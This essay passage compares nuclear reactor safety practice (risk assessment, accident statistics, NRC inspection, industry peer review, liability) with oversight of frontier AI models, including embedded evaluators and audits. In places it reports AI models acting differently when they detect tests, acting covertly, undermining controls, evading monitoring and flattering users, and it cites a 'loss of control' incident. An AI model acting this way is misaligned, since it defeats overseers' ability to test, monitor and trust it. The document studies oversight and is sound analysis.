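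Rogero explains that in engineering, decision-makers normally see an estimate of the risk if nobody does anything, a list of proposed precautions, and an estimate of the risk that would remain after them. He knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of this residual risk. He grants that companies in other industries seldom publish theirs either, since any number would be bad publicity, but he thinks AI companies owe the public one when everyone's life is at stake.

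A company could easily invent a single percentage for risk, and it would be hard to check. The NRC's background paper on risk assessment warns that even a reactor's results can't be reduced to one number. A company could instead publish a range, the assumptions that affect it most, and the level of risk at which it would stop. When the NRC's advisory committee first called for numerical goals in 1979, it expected that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but it still wanted the goals as a yardstick for that judgement.

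## Reactor-years of experience and the turnover of AI models

The simplest way to check a safety goal is to count accidents. According to the IAEA, the world's power reactors had run for 20,551 reactor-years by January 2026, when 415 were in operation. At the NRC's benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, we would expect about two such accidents by then. There have been more, but people disagree about how many.

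### Counting core melts

The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* counts three significant accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Raju's *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014) adds three in which less fuel melted, two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) and one at Greifswald in East Germany (1989). Rose and Sweeting's *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (2018) omits those three but includes a 1967 accident at Dumfries in Scotland that Raju doesn't list. Raju found that the IAEA doesn't keep a full list of accidents, and member states' reports to the agency stay public for only 12 months.

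Three cores melted at Fukushima, which also complicates the count. Raju counts each reactor separately, since each one's operating years are in the total, and gets eight accidents instead of six. Rose and Sweeting count Fukushima once, because one tsunami caused all three melts. Counting reactors is appropriate for estimating the risk at a single reactor, but the usual statistical formulas assume that accidents happen independently, so they need the number of events, which this table gives.

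| List | Events | One event per | Chance of at least this many if the true rate were 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | 6,900 reactor-years | 34% |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 5,100 reactor-years | 15% |
| Raju | 6 | 3,400 reactor-years | 2% |
| Raju's and Rose and Sweeting's combined | 7 | 2,900 reactor-years | 0.5% |

The industry's count of three accidents is quite compatible with the benchmark, while Raju's count of six makes it unlikely that the world's reactors met it. The conclusion therefore depends on how much fuel has to melt before an accident counts. At Saint-Laurent in 1969, 50 kilograms melted. In a PRA, core damage normally means that a large part of the core overheats, so the shorter lists are probably the fairer comparison.

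With so few accidents, chance has a considerable effect on the estimated rate. Rose and Sweeting used figures up to the end of 2011 and estimated a rate of one in 3,700 reactor-years from four events, but their 95% confidence interval runs from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548, a range that includes the benchmark.

A single average also hides any change over time. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core-damage events, or one in 1,900 reactor-years, but argues that the present risk is much lower because most of the ten happened early and many were at experimental reactors. Rose and Sweeting looked for this improvement in longer lists that include minor accidents. In one list, the yearly accident rate per reactor fell from 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. Another, shorter list showed no clear trend after the first few years. *Reassessing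 the safety of nuclear power* (2015) finds that accidents were becoming rarer but more severe. It estimates a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years, which works out at one in 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years.

### The rule of three

A long run without accidents proves less than one might expect. For accidents at a steady rate, as for the software failures discussed earlier, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rate × n), which falls to 5% when rate × n is about 3. After n years without an accident, therefore, the most anyone can say with 95% confidence is that

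rate < 3/n

By statisticians' rule of three, it takes 30,000 reactor-years without a core melt to show that melts happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. The 415 reactors now operating would need 72 years to accumulate that much experience. Showing that the stricter target for new plants is met, one melt in 100,000 reactor-years, would take 720 years.

From the start of 2013 to January 2026, reactors ran for about 5,300 reactor-years with no reported core melt. That record only supports a rate below one in 1,800 reactor-years. If Rose and Sweeting's estimate of one in 3,700 reactor-years were still correct, there would have been a 24% chance of no core melts in that period.

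The rule also assumes that no accidents have occurred. Because there have already been three, the world would need about 77,500 reactor-years in total to show a rate below one in 10,000. The present fleet would have to run for another 137 years without a fourth accident, and by then hardly any of today's reactors would still exist.

Getting a lower figure sooner requires PRA, which builds its estimate from failures common enough to count. Westinghouse's PRA for its AP1000 reactor gives a core damage frequency of about 5 in 10 million per reactor-year. By the rule of three, today's entire fleet would have to run for about 14,000 years without an accident to confirm that figure.

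Raju argues that the accident record already rules out such figures. He started by treating every possible accident rate as equally likely, then updated on the accidents. An Indian operator had given a rate of one in 10 million for its new Russian-designed reactors. Even counting Fukushima as a single accident, Raju calculated a probability of 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate was that low. Allowing for steady improvement in safety made such a low rate barely more plausible.

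He is right that the reactors in the record were nowhere near that safe, but the makers gave these figures for new designs, so accidents at old designs can't refute them. PRAs of older plants produced much higher numbers, some close to the rate Rose and Sweeting observed. TEPCO's estimate of one in a million is better evidence for Raju's suspicion, because it was for reactors that did melt. In WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, the physicist M. V. Ramana quotes what seems a sensible recommendation from a 2003 MIT study, to keep the historical record in mind because PRA is so uncertain.

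Raju also thinks the industry's stance on liability shows that it doesn't trust its own numbers. Westinghouse put the chance of a large release from an AP1000 at about 6 in 100 million a year. If such a release cost as much as the $166 billion attributed to Fukushima by 2015, the expected cost would be only about $10,000 a year per reactor, so a supplier that believed the figure could apparently afford to accept the risk. But a company that a single claim would bankrupt may refuse the risk even if it thinks a release is very unlikely.

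### Learning from near misses

Engineers can learn from events that stop short of a core melt. In the diesel example with shared failures, suppose a plant loses outside power and one diesel fails to start, but the other works and nothing is damaged. An analyst can rerun the PRA with those two failures set as certain and calculate how likely the rest of the accident was. The other diesel had a 7.7% chance of failing too, well above its usual 3%, because one failure makes a shared cause more likely. If it had failed, the crew would have had a 10% chance of failing to restore power. The event therefore had about a 0.8% chance of ending in core damage.

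By the same figures, plants lose outside power and at least one diesel about 250 times as often as they suffer core damage in this way. Near misses therefore provide far more data than accidents, although the 0.8% figure is only as reliable as the PRA it comes from.

The lessons of a near miss also have to reach the people who could use them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as the crew at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, and its operators found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

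Countries now report such events to a system that the IAEA runs with the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body. The IAEA says operators have shared their experience through international systems like this one for 50 years. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) collects the lessons from three of those years, which concern management and human performance as well as equipment. According to PreventionWeb's *Nuclear power plant operating experience*, member states submitted 246 reports in that time. That is roughly one for every five or six reactor-years.

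### Standard designs in France

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences observes in *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* that people often respond to a foreign accident by saying "we don't build our reactors that way". Sometimes they are right, so we may learn little about one plant from a reactor-year at another. France reduced this problem by building its reactors in large series. Its operator, EDF, has 32 reactors of about 900 megawatts, 20 of 1,300 and four of 1,450, plus one of a newer design at Flamanville.

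The 32 reactors in the largest series are nearly identical, so together they add 32 reactor-years of experience every year. By the rule of three, 94 years without a particular fault would be enough to show that it occurs less than once in 1,000 reactor-years, whereas a one-off reactor would need 3,000 years. A bigger series also lets operators use a fault found in one reactor to fix the others. In 1991 a test at Bugey 3 revealed a leak from a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel. EDF inspected its other reactors, found more cracks, and went on to replace the lids across its fleet.

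Defects are shared just as widely. Late in 2021, inspectors at Civaux 1, one of France's four largest reactors, found cracks in pipes that carry emergency cooling water to the core. The cause was stress corrosion, in which a metal under tension cracks in a corrosive environment. EDF shut down the other three reactors of that design, then found similar cracks at Penly 1, which belongs to the 1,300-megawatt series. French nuclear output in 2022 was the lowest in more than 30 years, partly because of the inspections and repairs and partly because of delayed maintenance.

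EDF blamed the cracks mainly on the layout of the pipes. The 900-megawatt reactors had a different layout and were largely unaffected. France kept much of its electricity supply because it had not standardised its reactors completely. The inspection at Civaux found the cracks before any pipe broke, and EDF knew immediately which other reactors to check.

### How long AI models last

Reactors change slowly enough for this experience to remain useful. In 2025, two new reactors joined the world's grids and four closed permanently. Most nuclear electricity comes from reactors that have run for 30 to 50 years, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*.

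AI models stay at the frontier for a much shorter time. Epoch AI tracked which model scored highest on its Capabilities Index and found that 17 models held the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Before them, GPT-4 led for 352 days. Some models took the lead by less than the margin of error, so counting only clear improvements would lengthen several models' time in the lead.

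Models stay in use after they lose the lead. GPT-5 led for 61 days in 2025, but developers can use it for 16 months. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI's schedule as it stood in November 2026.

| Model | Release | End of access for developers | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |
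| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for its generally available models, unless safety or legal concerns require it to act faster.

### What a billion users can find

AI models have short lifetimes, but they accumulate operating experience quickly because they are used so heavily. Chatbots have more than a billion weekly users between them. If each user makes ten requests a week, a fault that appears once in a million requests will appear 10,000 times a week.

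AI companies can find and undo a design fault in days, an advantage no reactor operator has. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. The company's tests and small-scale trials had looked good, but users complained within days, and OpenAI withdrew the update within a week.

However, experience with a model shows only what that model can do and has had occasion to do. Epoch AI reports in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws by itself. Years of conversations with weaker chatbots could not have shown how people, or the model itself, would use an ability that those chatbots lacked.

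Operating experience leaves a similar gap when the opportunity for a failure is rare. Years of running RBMK reactors at high power did not show how they would behave at low power with most of their control rods out. Likewise, a billion people asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets give a model no chance to misuse access to a company's servers. If a model also behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, the cases that developers watch most closely may be the least representative.

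For a hazard that comes from the model itself, the number of models matters more than the number of requests, since every copy of a model has the same flaw. None of the 17 models that have led Epoch AI's index caused a global catastrophe. If each had the same chance of causing one, that record would show, with 95% confidence, only that the chance was below about one in six per model. (The rule of three gives 3/17, which is slightly too high for so small a sample.) The record supports even less than that, because the 17 were not repeated trials of one system. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

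### What a new model inherits

Some experience carries over from one model to the next. A company that replaces a model may keep the safeguards outside it, such as a limit on which files it can open, although a more capable successor may find a way round them. Engineers can expect some of the same weaknesses in models that share an architecture. Knowledge of training methods also carries over. A critic quoted by VentureBeat blamed GPT-4o's flattery on training that rewarded responses people liked. If the critic is right, developers should look for flattery in any model they train in a similar way.

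Records of past incidents can become tests for the next model, much as engineers check a reactor for faults found in similar reactors. Counting incidents is less useful, because the count depends on how hard people look. One of the lists that Rose and Sweeting studied has 54 nuclear accidents in the United States, though the rate elsewhere would predict about 15. They couldn't tell whether American plants were worse or Americans kept better records. An AI company that investigates its models thoroughly could likewise look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

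People also have to pass the lessons on. Epoch AI tested whether models improve by playing the same complex board game repeatedly, and by July 2026 had found little evidence that they do.

After a model is retrained, its behaviour has to be measured again. OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests on both the old model and its replacement and compare the results before switching. Safety properties can also change. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor, so earlier success at reading models' reasoning is weaker evidence that the same methods will work on this one.

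Another example is the study in which training cut covert actions by a version of o3 from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI will shut o3 down on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol in its place. The study is still evidence that the training method can work, but the 0.4% rate is for that version of o3, so someone has to measure how often GPT-6.1 Sol acts covertly.

Retiring a model makes it harder for researchers to compare it with newer ones, as Anthropic acknowledges. SaferAI, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play the cybersecurity specialists in its risk models, and nobody will be able to repeat that work on Anthropic's own platforms after 30 November 2026. Some older tests also won't run on newer models, because from Claude 4.7 onwards Anthropic's interface rejects requests that change the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are.

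Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights, the numbers that training produces. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but, according to the company, kept it available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to developers. The main obstacle to keeping every model available is computing capacity, which the company wants for new releases.

### Slower releases and common designs

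Slower progress would give developers more time to learn from each model. Suppose an opportunity for serious harm arises once in a billion requests, and a model takes it one time in 100. At ten billion requests a week, the model would commit one harmful act every ten weeks on average. The problem would have about a 50% chance of showing up within seven weeks, but a 99% chance within a year. If companies waited a year between frontier models, they would be much more likely to find the problem before they trained a successor in the same way.

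That calculation favours waiting by assuming that one model handles all the requests and that somebody recognises the harmful act. Waiting for the first case is no use if that case would be a catastrophe, so the extra time would have to go into deliberate testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they retire models as safer ones become available. If that is true, slower releases would also leave people using the less safe models for longer.

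Another option is to standardise, with companies building on a few designs that rarely change. Each design would be better understood, but a defect in one would affect more users. AI is already more uniform than the French fleet in one respect, because every copy of a model has the same weights. A fault is therefore present in every copy until the company corrects it, though it can correct them all at once. France could import electricity while its reactors were shut, but a hospital that relies on one model would need a replacement that doesn't share the fault. Models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes.

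Standardising tests is more promising than standardising models. Companies could agree on a set of tests based on past incidents, run it unchanged on every new model, and keep the previous model available long enough for outsiders to compare the two. They would have to keep the tests out of the training data and add more as models gained new abilities.

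## Licensing, inspection and industry peer review

Shared tests do little good unless someone can make companies run them and act on the results. In the United States, reactor owners answer to a regulator that can close their plants, to inspectors who work on site, to an industry body that grades them, and to one another through a shared insurance scheme. By December 2026, AI companies had rough equivalents of some of these.

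### Licensing and resident inspectors

An American power reactor cannot legally run without a licence from the NRC. Owners of most of today's plants needed one permit to build and a separate licence to operate. The NRC can fine an owner or order a shutdown. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for about two years.

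Licensing also depends on written requirements. One NRC design rule requires that, when a reactor is producing power, the fast feedback in its core tends to counteract a rapid rise in reactivity. An RBMK at low power would not have met this rule. The number of accidents licensing has prevented is hard to estimate because there is no comparable fleet of unlicensed reactors. Licensing doesn't catch every problem, since the reactor that melted at Three Mile Island had received its operating licence little more than a year earlier.

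The NRC began stationing inspectors at plants in the late 1970s, and most sites now have at least two. NRC rules give them "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to a regular employee's, and forbid plant staff to warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors normally leave a site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They can't shut down a reactor themselves, but they report to officials who can.

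### Peer review and shared liability

After Three Mile Island, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other plants visits each plant, and INPO grades the plant. Chief executives see one another's grades, but the public doesn't. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium.

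INPO has no legal powers, and it had criticised Peach Bottom for years with little effect. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO sent the owner a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes these events and argues that peer pressure worked partly because the companies knew the NRC backed it.

According to INPO, a typical plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and almost none by 2010. Astral Codex Ten reports that the rate of nuclear "events" fell more than fourfold after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and credits probabilistic risk assessment. But INPO, resident inspectors and better training all arrived in the same period, and owners also had money at stake. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety didn't worsen, and improved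 on some measures, after deregulation gave many owners a stronger financial reason to keep their plants running. Safety did improve, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created the insurance scheme. Each site now carries about $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor owner in the country has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, whoever was at fault. With some 94 reactors, the total is about $16 billion. Beyond that limit, the industry's liability ends and Congress decides what to do. The Fukushima accident cost $166 billion, about ten times the limit.

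The scheme gives owners a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. However, the cap means they don't bear the full cost of a disaster at their own plant. The size of an owner's contribution also doesn't depend on its safety record. There is little evidence that the Act has made reactors safer. It does guarantee some money for victims, and AI companies have no comparable pool.

### The hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

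The NRC had good reason to watch the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Its relief valve had stuck open in 1977, a near miss that foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident. In June 1985 the plant lost the pumps that supplied water to its steam generators. Twelve pieces of equipment malfunctioned within 20 minutes, according to Astral Codex Ten, and the relief valve stuck open again. Two operators had to run downstairs to unlock the rooms where they could restart the backup pumps by hand.

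In 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of its reactor vessel. The NRC asked owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's next refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency never issued it and agreed to let the plant run until mid-February 2002.

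In March, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about 17 centimetres of steel in the lid. The pressure was being held back only by a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick, which was not designed for that purpose. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery had been about 0.6%.

The warning signs included photographs from a refuelling in 2000, which showed rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and rust that kept clogging air filters inside the containment building. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost, and had in effect demanded absolute proof of a safety problem before it would act. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information, and later paid a $5.45 million fine and a $28 million settlement.

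Astral Codex Ten draws the lesson that corrosion in an organisation's culture can be as dangerous as corrosion in metal. At Davis-Besse the inspectors had access, independence and clear standards, and their agency, the NRC, had the power to close the plant but hesitated to use it. Still, workers found the hole during an inspection the NRC had insisted on, so oversight didn't fail completely, though it came close.

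### Evaluators inside AI companies

Regulators can check a reactor before it starts up, which is when its nuclear dangers begin, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training and testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose well before the stage when outsiders usually test a model, which is shortly before its public release. A licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent the attack.

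In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what the company removed.

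This arrangement is stronger than the earlier one, under which Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence about the pace of its research. It doesn't yet cover SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks. SecureBio has narrower access and needs permission to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Unlike a bank, which doesn't choose its examiners, Anthropic chose METR.

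OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), cited earlier as thezvi, says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

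The assessors have much less access than employees do. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to staff, according to a researcher interviewed in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

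Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the promise. Judging by the published terms, it does seem to fall short.

| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
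|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Equivalent to plant employees' | Close to that of internal risk assessors | Set for each assessment |
| Chosen by | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who can stop the work | The NRC or the owner | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Standards to inspect against | Federal rules and the plant's licence | Mainly company policies | Mainly company claims and tests |

### The White House accord and the law

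The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding than the nuclear rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes it as voluntary, with internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making it legally binding. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place a month later, by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

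Illinois has an AI audit law, so a company can't decline to be audited. The European Commission has broader powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, have its own experts evaluate a model, restrict the model's availability in Europe or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But keeping a model off the European market doesn't stop an American company from training it or using it internally.

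Courts can also act after something has gone wrong. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it is a slow way to stop a training run.

### Inspecting what nobody understands

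Yudkowsky and Soares expect little from inspection while AI remains so poorly understood. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, they argue that a rulebook is little use to people who don't understand what they are working with.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reaches a similar conclusion about audits, though not about outsiders. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Like Rogero, she worries that training may only teach a model to pass the tests. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can.

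INPO takes nearly the opposite approach and relies on confidentiality to make plant operators candid. The power companies that founded it mostly had regional monopolies, so they had little to lose by helping one another, whereas AI companies compete directly. Cotra says that legal and social obstacles make it hard for AI companies to share details privately, so they learn mainly from what their rivals publish, which seldom contains enough detail to copy. Publication would also help outsiders recognise an evaluator that was too friendly to the company.

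Outsiders can learn useful things without a theory of how neural networks work. ETV Bharat reports that METR, after seeing Anthropic's private data, judged that the company's public risk report in August understated how much its progress was accelerating. An inspector can also check whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses a model. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that this check wouldn't show whether the monitoring could catch a model that tries to evade it.

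### Whether regulation priced out safe reactors

Other critics worry that regulators will stop too much. Nuclear power has replaced a great deal of coal, and Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that it prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. If regulation made safe reactors too expensive to build, it may have led to many deaths that those reactors would have prevented.

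Construction costs rose. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that American reactors begun around 1967 cost $600 to $900 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, before interest. Those begun about five years later cost $1,800 to $2,500, even though they were finished before the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors still under construction when the accident happened cost $1,800 to $11,000. Owners had to redo finished work as the rules changed, and delays were especially expensive when interest rates were high.

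Regulation's share of the increase is much less clear. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision was a response to safety rules, so soft costs and regulatory costs overlap. Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Lovering and colleagues reported falling costs in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors but has repeatedly built standard designs. Other researchers questioned the Korean data.

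Astral Codex Ten describes plant owners who couldn't move a button on a control panel without extensive test data, but argues that such intrusive regulation follows from the mathematics of risk, since a single overlooked path is enough to cause an accident. That justifies examining every path, but not spending the same amount on each, and regulators use risk assessment partly to identify which ones matter least. Accidents are also bad for business, as American support for nuclear power fell from 70–80% in the early 1970s to below 40% after Three Mile Island.

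The main drawback of licensing and inspection for AI would probably be delay. Six METR staff in an office are a trivial expense for Anthropic. But the NRC took almost four years to license the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, while an AI model typically leads Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks. Licensing every model at that speed would bring frontier development close to a halt, which some people would welcome. Inspectors who stay with a company from one model to the next needn't cause such a delay. A more worrying precedent is that owners had to modify half-built reactors as the rules changed, since early standards for AI will almost certainly need revising too.
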